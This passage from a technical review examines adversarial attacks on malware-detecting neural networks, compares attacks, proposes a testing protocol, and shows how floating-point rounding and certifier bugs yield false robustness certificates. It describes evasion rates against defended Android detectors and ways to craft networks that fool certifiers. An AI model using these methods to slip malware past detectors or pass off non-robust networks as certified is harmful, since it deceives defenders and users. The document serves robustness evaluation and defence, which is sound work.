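Each term rises smoothly from near 0 for a very small change to near 1 for a large one. A change of 0.01 counts as 0.09 of a feature, and a change of 0.5 as 0.996. The attack takes up to 1,000 steps that lower both the correct class's lead and this count. After each step it resets the smallest changes to zero, resetting more of them if the network is already fooled.

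σ-zero also rescales each gradient so that its largest entry has size 1. This helps with saturated neurons whose slopes are tiny, but no rescaling can rescue a gradient that the computer has rounded to zero.

The result of σ-zero can still contain values between 0 and 1, and rounding them can ruin an attack. If an attack changes twenty features from 0 to 0.4, rounding at 0.5 undoes every change. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025) instead sort the features by the size of their change, then switch them fully, one at a time, until the detector classifies the file as harmless. On an undefended detector, one well-known ℓ2 attack succeeded 100 per cent of the time with this method, compared with 49 per cent with the next best rounding method.

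Their own attack, σ-binary, builds this rounding into a search similar to σ-zero. Once the search has settled, the attack also varies how far past the boundary it aims, because the best solution before rounding does not always lead to the best binary one. They tested it on Android malware detectors with 10,000 binary features. The table gives the percentage of malicious apps that evaded each defended detector with no limit on the number of altered features. PGD, or projected gradient descent, takes repeated small steps along the gradient.

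| Defence | PGD (ℓ2) | σ-zero | σ-binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with one attack (AT-rFGSM) | 89.2 | 86.0 | 99.5 |
| Adversarial training with several attacks (AT-MaxMA) | 91.8 | 92.6 | 96.6 |
| Adversarial training plus a detector of altered inputs (PAD-SMA) | 79.9 | 79.6 | 94.6 |

PAD-SMA is the most instructive case for judging stabilisation. In an earlier evaluation, its accuracy stayed above 83 per cent under 15 gradient-based attacks with no size limits. The σ-binary attack evaded it on 36 per cent of the apps by altering fewer than 10 features, and on 90 per cent by altering up to 50. The 15 failed attacks were weak evidence of robustness because they shared weaknesses, including poor rounding and few steps. The stabilised networks of 2021 have been tested against only two attacks.

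Jafari and Shameli-Sendi worked only with features and relied on an approximate method for turning altered features back into apps. Their success rates therefore do not measure how many working apps would evade detection.

### Comparing and combining attacks

How well an attack performs also depends on its software implementation. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on image classifiers, allowing at most 2,000 runs of the network or its gradient per image. It used the smallest change that any attack found for each image as the best available estimate of the distance, then scored each attack by how close it came to these estimates.

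The score uses the area under the curve of robust accuracy against ε, which equals the average attack distance. For example, if three files have attack distances of 0, 4 and 8, with 0 for a file that the network already misclassifies, robust accuracy is 2/3 up to ε = 4 and 1/3 from there to 8. The area is 2/3 × 4 + 1/3 × 4 = 4, the average of the three distances. An attack distance can't be shorter than the distance to the nearest error, so the area is an upper limit on the average distance from the test inputs to an error. Robust accuracy at a single ε does not determine the average attack distance. At ε = 10, a network with every file at distance 9.9 has a robust accuracy of 0, while one with 70 per cent of files at 10.1 and the rest at 0 has a robust accuracy of 70 per cent, even though its average distance is only about 7.1.

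The score is the amount by which an attack lowers the area, divided by the amount by which the combined result lowers it. For an attack that never succeeds, the area is the clean accuracy times the largest distance in the combined result, here 2/3 × 8 = 5.33. The combined result lowers this by 1.33, to 4. An attack that found distances of 0, 6 and 8 would lower it by only 0.67, for a score of 50 per cent.

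The best ℓ1 attack on CIFAR-10 was PDPGD, which scored 93.2 per cent. The original version of the APGD attack scored 90.9 per cent, but a version in a different software library scored only about 26 per cent. The main difference was that the weaker version restarted five times by default, which used up its allowed runs before it could try smaller changes.

The Brendel–Bethge attack in the library Foolbox was among the least effective attacks. Its ℓ1 version fooled the networks on only 38 per cent of images, even with no limit on the size of the change, although Brendel and colleagues had reported success rates close to 100 per cent on their own set of networks. The default settings or the implementation may explain the low figure. In 2021 the attack clearly worked on the original networks, since it reduced PDFRate accuracy to almost zero, but it may have worked less well on the stabilised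 ones.

No attack scored 100 per cent, so testers should combine several. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) combines minimum-norm attacks and takes the smallest change found for each input as the tightest upper limit on its distance to the decision boundary. It also notes that aiming at one class can help an attack even when any wrong class would count as a success, though this makes no difference for a malware detector with two classes.

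*AttackBench* does not cover malware, but its method transfers easily. A comparison of malware detectors must also account for their thresholds, which affect which files they catch. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) sets every detector to the same false-alarm rate and attacks only malware that all the detectors catch. Otherwise, a stabilised detector could look more robust only because it misses the files that are easiest to disguise.

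### A protocol for stabilised networks

These methods suggest the following test:

1. **State the claim.** Specify the norm, the coding of the features, the changes an attacker may make and the inputs to average over. A claim about uniform inputs and a claim about real malware need separate tests.
2. **Check the neurons.** Use the distance formula on 10,000 random inputs and on the test files, before and after stabilisation. Count how many decisions change.
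3. **Match the detectors.** Set both networks to the same false-alarm rate and keep only the malware that both detect.
4. **Attack each file in several ways.** Use σ-binary, APGD, PDPGD, JSMA and Brendel–Bethge, and calculate gradients with the first layer's sums scaled down. Also try successful changes to the original network on the stabilised one, and the reverse. Record the smallest successful change for each file.
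5. **Look for signs of a broken attack.** With no limit on the changes, attacks should succeed on nearly every file, unless the rules forbid the necessary edits. An attack that uses no gradients should not do better than those that do. One candidate is the Pointwise Attack in *Foolbox* (2017), which needs only the network's decisions and tries to minimise the number of altered features.
6. **Compare the attacks with exact answers** on networks small enough to solve.
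7. **Repeat with several trained networks.** With 1,000 files, sampling error alone is about 3 percentage points around a robust accuracy of 70 per cent, and different training runs add more variation. Report the whole curve as well as the figure at one budget.
8. **Build working files** from a sample of the altered features, and count separately how many still run and evade detection.

For step 6, a computer can classify every possible input to a network with 20 binary features, since there are only 1,048,576. Any input one flip from an input of the other class has distance 1. Any remaining input one flip from those has distance 2, and so on until every input has a distance. This works for sigmoid networks too. For small ReLU networks, mixed-integer programming can also find the exact ℓ1 distance. A complete verifier is another option. Brau and colleagues note that it supplies a counterexample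 whenever the network is not robust, so it also serves as an attack.

Comparing an attack's estimates with the exact distances on small networks shows whether stabilisation makes the attack less accurate. If, for example, the attack overestimates the average distance by 5 per cent on the original networks and by 40 per cent on the stabilised ones, much of an apparent gain on the full-sized networks could be due to the attack's error. If the errors are similar, the gain is more credible, although larger networks may behave differently.

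For PDFRate, a tester could check the main result exactly by classifying every variant of a file with one to five of its 135 features flipped. There are about 360 million such variants. With 64 neurons in the first layer, classifying them all takes about 6 trillion multiplications and additions, which a current graphics processor can do in seconds. If no variant changes the decision, the file withstands every attack of up to five flips, barring rounding errors. This method is infeasible for Hidost at ε = 24, because there are about 10²⁷ ways to flip twelve of 961 features.

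The 2021 attacks already showed that almost none of the PDFRate files were safe at ε = 10 in the original network. If those attacks succeeded with whole flips, exhaustive search is needed only for the stabilised network. If that search showed that, say, 60 per cent of the files withstand all combinations of five flips, it would prove a large improvement on those files, regardless of the gradients.

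## Do the guarantees hold when the network runs in floating point?

The proofs behind certified radii assume exact arithmetic, but computers round most results. The rounding errors are usually tiny but can still make a certificate false, and an attacker who chooses a network's weights can make them large.

### Where rounding enters

A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant binary digits: 11 in float16, 24 in float32 and 53 in float64. Most trained networks use float32, which rounds each result by at most one part in 2²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸. The relative error can become much larger when large numbers cancel. Float32 numbers near one million are 1/16 apart, so adding 3.14159 to 1,000,000 gives 1,000,003.125. Subtracting the million then leaves 3.125 instead of 3.14159.

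Rounding affects a guarantee in two places:

- **The network's execution.** The proof concerns exact scores, but the deployed network compares rounded ones. Close to the decision boundary, rounding can change which score is highest.
- **The certifier's computation.** A Lipschitz certificate divides the score gap by a constant. If rounding makes the gap too large or the constant too small, the certified radius is too large.

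Each place needs its own remedy, because a perfectly calculated certificate does not stop the network from rounding.

### An exact formula with inexact results

Even the distance formula for one neuron can give a false certificate in floating point. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) computed the ℓ2 radius |w·x − θ|/‖w‖₂ and moved the input that distance directly towards the boundary. They then searched thousands of neighbouring floating-point values for one that changed the decision without exceeding the computed radius.

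On random linear classifiers with up to 100 inputs, this succeeded about half the time. That figure includes changes that were slightly longer than the radius but counted as within it because the computer had also rounded their length. When Jin and colleagues used a guaranteed upper limit on the length instead, the success rate was about 5 per cent. For linear classifiers trained to separate pairs of MNIST digits, the highest success rates were 23 per cent with the rounded length and 0.16 per cent with the upper limit.

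They also tested a mixed-integer verifier on a network with 100 hidden neurons. For each of 9,671 MNIST images, they found a change that altered the network's decision, then ran the verifier on changes of that size. For 1,531 images (16 per cent), the verifier wrongly certified that no change of that size could alter the decision.

The rounding error in a radius depends on the numbers involved, so subtracting a small safety margin from every radius does not always work. With inputs of about three billion and correspondingly tiny weights, Jin and colleagues produced an error of about 1,000 in the radius. They recommend interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower limit, always rounded down, and an upper limit, always rounded up. The lower limit on the radius is then safe to report. This reduced the attack's success on random linear classifiers to zero. But it covers only the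 certifier's computation, so rounding inside a network still needs a separate bound.

### Power iteration and Gram iteration

Certifying a whole network also requires the spectral norm of each layer's weight matrix. Algorithms approximate this norm iteratively, and some approach it from below, so stopping early gives an underestimate that can make the certified distance too large.

Power iteration estimates the spectral norm of M, which is the largest factor by which M stretches any vector. It starts with a random vector v and repeatedly multiplies it by MᵀM, where Mᵀ is the transpose of M. This turns v towards the direction that M stretches most. The estimate is ‖Mv‖₂/‖v‖₂, the factor by which M stretches v, so it is never too high, but it is too low until v points in exactly the right direction.

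Underestimating a layer's norm makes the certified radius too large. If the estimates for ten layers are each 1 per cent too low, the radius is 10.6 per cent larger than the exact norms would justify. The certificate may still be true, because multiplying the layers' norms usually overestimates the network's Lipschitz constant, but it is unproven.

Gram iteration updates the matrix instead of a vector, replacing M with MᵀM and then repeating this on the result. After k steps, it computes the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) and takes the square root of that norm k times. The Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm, so this estimate of M's spectral norm is never too low. Each step squares the singular values, so the largest soon dominates and the overestimate shrinks toward zero.

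Suppose M multiplies the first entry of a vector by 3 and the second by 2, so its spectral norm is 3. The table shows both estimates when power iteration starts from (1, 1).

| Steps | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.550 | 3.606 |
| 1 | 2.859 | 3.138 |
| 2 | 2.969 | 3.014 |
| 3 | 2.994 | 3.0003 |

If power iteration started from (0, 1), its estimate would stay at 2 however long it ran, and the radius would be 50 per cent too large.

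Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues introduced Gram iteration in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023) and proved that every step gives an upper bound. In their tests, it converged to within the computer's precision in fewer than 12 steps, while power iteration had not converged after 2,000. Each Gram step takes more computation than a power iteration step because it multiplies two matrices instead of a matrix and a vector. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, so a certifier still has to account for rounding during the iteration.

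### Verifying the certifier's code

A program that computes guarantees can contain bugs even if the theorem behind it is correct. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, wrote a certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks code against a mathematical specification. Assuming a few standard facts of linear algebra, they prove that whenever the program certifies an output, no change to the input within the stated ℓ2 radius alters the network's decision in exact arithmetic. The program uses Gram iteration and stores numbers as exact fractions. It shortens the fractions after each step to keep them manageable, and adds an upper bound on the resulting error to its estimate.

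Tobler and colleagues also found three flaws in the certifier released with *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, which uses power iteration.

The most damaging problem was a programming error. Power iteration rescales its vector to length 1 after each step, and the code added 10⁻⁹ to the length before dividing, to avoid division by zero. If a layer's weights are very small, this added amount is larger than the length. The vector then shrinks at every step, and the estimated norm is far too low.

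To exploit the error, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network with 98.45 per cent clean accuracy, then repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubled those in its last. The changes cancel out, so the network's true Lipschitz constant stayed practically the same, but the certifier's estimate of it fell sharply. The certifier reported that 98.42 per cent of the 10,000 test images were both correctly classified and robust at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. Attacks within that radius succeeded on 8,682 of the images it had certified, so the network's robust accuracy was at most 13.2 per cent. Someone could publish such a network online, and users who checked it with the faulty certifier would wrongly conclude that it was robust.

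The second flaw was that the certifier approved any output whose class scores were all equal, at every radius, even though the input could lie exactly on the decision boundary. Only the third flaw came from rounding. For a toy network with weights of about 10⁻³⁸, the computer rounded the Lipschitz constant to zero, so the certifier approved every output at every radius.

On an MNIST network trained for robustness, the verified certifier certified 95.74 per cent of test images at a radius of 0.3, almost as many as the unverified program's 95.76 per cent. But it computes with exact fractions, which is slow. Calculating the Lipschitz bounds took 17 minutes for this network and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network.

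### False certificates from the network's own rounding

The Dafny proof removes rounding from the certifier but still assumes that the network computes exactly. Murray showed that although a Lipschitz certificate usually underestimates the distance to the boundary, this safety margin is not enough to make up for the network's rounding.

A false certificate is an input that the verified certifier approves at some radius, together with a second input within that radius that the float32 network classifies differently. Murray collected 30 of these for each of three float32 networks from the Dafny study, trained on MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10, by crossing the decision boundary from a test image and then searching back along the line towards that image. The radii were only about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ in float32. They were larger in float16, between 4 × 10⁻⁴ and 9 × 10⁻³, and smaller in float64,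 at most 5 × 10⁻¹⁵.

Murray then searched for false certificates that would matter to a user, starting from unmodified test images at the standard radii of 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141 and allowing only altered images with ordinary 8-bit pixel values. The search found none. It may have missed some, but probably not many, because rounding can falsify a certificate only if it makes up for both the score gap beyond what the certificate requires and the looseness of the Lipschitz bound. The rounding errors in these networks are far too small to do that.

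An attacker can change that by choosing the biases. Murray added 1,000,000 to the bias of every neuron in the MNIST network's last hidden layer and chose output biases that cancel this. In exact arithmetic, the network's behaviour hardly changes. Its Lipschitz constant stays the same because biases do not affect it. In float32, rounding the large numbers loses the small differences between the scores, as in the example with 3.14159, and the rounding error in the outputs grows about a millionfold.

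The alteration barely changed the network's clean accuracy, which fell from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent. The certifier approved 9,549 of the altered network's test images at a radius of 0.3, and Murray found a counterexample for 24 of them, or 0.25 per cent. After similar changes to the other networks, 204 certificates for Fashion MNIST (2.5 per cent) and 370 for CIFAR-10 (7.9 per cent) proved false. The true numbers may be higher, because the search was not exhaustive.

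### A separate bound on rounding

Rounding can move the scores of two inputs apart by a fixed amount even when the inputs are as close together as the number format allows. The rounded network therefore has no useful Lipschitz constant, so using a larger constant cannot account for rounding. Murray keeps the exact network's constant and adds a separate bound on how far rounding can move the scores.

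Let m be the computed difference between the top score and another class's score at the input x, and let L limit how fast the exact difference can change. Let E₀ be the largest possible rounding error in the difference at x, and E_ε the largest at any input within ε of x. The certifier requires

m > Lε + E₀ + E_ε

for every other class. The proof goes from the rounded network to the exact one and back:

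1. The exact difference at x is at least m − E₀.
2. At any input within ε, the exact difference is at least m − E₀ − Lε.
3. The computed difference there is at least m − E₀ − Lε − E_ε, which is positive, so the top class still wins.

With m = 2, L = 4 and ε = 0.3, the exact certificate requires a difference of 1.2, which leaves 0.8 to spare. The check still succeeds if the two rounding terms add up to less than 0.8.

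To find these terms, the certifier follows the error through the network. Let D_k be the most that the rounded outputs of layer k can differ from the exact ones. Then

D_k = α_k D_(k−1) + β_k, with D₀ = 0.

The factor α_k, which is slightly larger than the layer's spectral norm, multiplies the error from earlier layers. The term β_k accounts for the new rounding error at this layer, which grows with the biases, the weights, the number of inputs and how large those inputs can be. The certifier also checks at every layer that no number can become too large for the floating-point format.

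Murray's certifier rejected all the false certificates described above, and certified nothing at the standard radii for the networks with inflated biases.

### What the rounding bound costs

The table gives the percentage of test inputs certified for six float32 networks. HIGGS is a physics data set with 28 features, and the two EMNIST sets contain handwritten letters and digits. The "measured" column also uses the actual sizes of the numbers and errors inside the network, obtained by running each input through it in float64. This extra run is practical before deployment.

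| Data set | ℓ2 radius | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | Rounding included, measured | Milliseconds per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.7 | 95.5 | 95.7 | 2.0–5.3 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 83.7 | 82.2 | 83.0 | 3.8–9.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.1 | 18.9 | 33.0 | 5.7–14.3 |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 82.9 | 76.8 | 81.6 | 4.1–13.9 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 86.2 | 85.0 | 85.7 | 3.5–8.0 |
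| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 77.8 | 74.1 | 76.2 | 7.7–16.4 |

Without the measurements, few certificates are lost except on CIFAR-10, where more than half are. The main difference is that CIFAR-10 inputs are longer relative to the radius. A typical CIFAR-10 image is about 207 times as long as the radius, compared with 35 times for 62-class EMNIST. Longer inputs allow more rounding error, and a smaller radius makes the Lipschitz term smaller. Network size does not explain the loss, because the EMNIST network has the same hidden layers as the CIFAR-10 network and loses only 1.2 points.

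Murray also runs Gram iteration in float64 and adds a proven limit on its rounding error to the result. This takes about 20 seconds for CIFAR-10, while Tobler and colleagues needed 19 hours with exact fractions on an older laptop.

Accounting for rounding weakens the results of ERAN, an existing verifier, more than those of Murray's certifier. Murray modified ERAN to favour it in the float32 comparison, and ERAN had to cover a smaller region around each image than Murray's certifier did. On CIFAR-10, the share of images that ERAN could prove correctly classified and robust still fell from 41.3 to 3.0 per cent once it included rounding, while the share for Murray's certifier fell from 36.0 to 27.5 per cent.

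Neither tool lost any certificates to rounding in float64, but both failed to certify anything in float16. Murray's limit on the rounding error of a float16 sum is useless for a layer with CIFAR-10's 3,072 inputs because it is larger than the combined size of the terms. Designers can still store weights in float16 to save memory, but they have to run the network in float32 or float64 to use these guarantees.

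Murray checked the theory with the proof assistant Rocq, but the Python program that produced the results has no such proof. The theory also assumes standard rounding, which some software does not follow. TensorFlow, for example, replaces extremely small float32 results with zero. Murray extends the bounds to this case on paper, but not to every specialised chip.

### Exact sums in stabilised neurons

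A neuron stabilised for ℓ1 avoids rounding in its weighted sum. Its inputs and weights are all +1 or −1, so every partial sum is a whole number between −n and n. Float32 represents all whole numbers up to 16,777,216 exactly, and float16 all those up to 2,048. The sum is therefore exact for Hidost's 961 features even in float16, whatever order the computer adds them in. Bfloat16, another common 16-bit format, represents all whole numbers exactly only up to 256, which is enough for PDFRate's 135 features but not for Hidost's.

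Before stabilisation, the additions can introduce rounding errors. For a float32 neuron with 961 binary inputs and weights no larger than 1, the total error in the weighted sum is at most about 0.03. A much smaller error can still reverse the decision on an input close enough to the threshold.

To avoid rounding errors in the sum, the designer must store the weights as +1 and −1 rather than as fractions such as ±0.1. In float64, 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 gives 0.30000000000000004, so a neuron with weights of 0.1 can exceed a threshold of 0.3 when its sum should equal the threshold. If a sigmoid neuron needs its original scale, the computer can add the whole numbers first, subtract the threshold and then multiply by the common factor.

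The threshold is still a real number, and rescaling it can introduce an error. Dividing a threshold of 0.3 by a largest weight of 0.1 gives 2.9999999999999996 in float64. An input with a weighted sum of 3 should be a tie, but the neuron outputs +1. The computer can compare a whole number with the stored threshold exactly. It should add the threshold last, because starting from a fractional threshold would cause rounding in the partial sums.

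Exact sums can also tie with the threshold, and Raviv and colleagues do not define sign(0), so the designer has to choose an output for ties and use the same rule in the network and the certifier. On binary inputs, placing the threshold midway between two possible sums prevents ties, but erasing a feature can bring them back. For example, if the threshold is 0 and the sum is 1, erasing a feature that contributed +1 makes the sum 0, and the tie rule determines whether the decision changes. A guarantee for every change smaller than 1 holds under either rule, but a guarantee that includes changes of exactly 1 may not.

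If every first-layer neuron is stabilised and outputs only ±1, a minimum distance from an input to every first-layer boundary still guarantees the network's decision under flips and erasures in floating point. The later layers may round, but they receive the same numbers as they did before the flips and erasures, so they round the same way if they run the same operations in the same order.

The main 2021 experiments do not meet these conditions, because Raviv and colleagues used sigmoid neurons and stabilised only some of the first layer. Murray's theory does not cover sigmoids, because it requires activation functions that a computer evaluates exactly, such as ReLU, and evaluating a sigmoid introduces rounding error.
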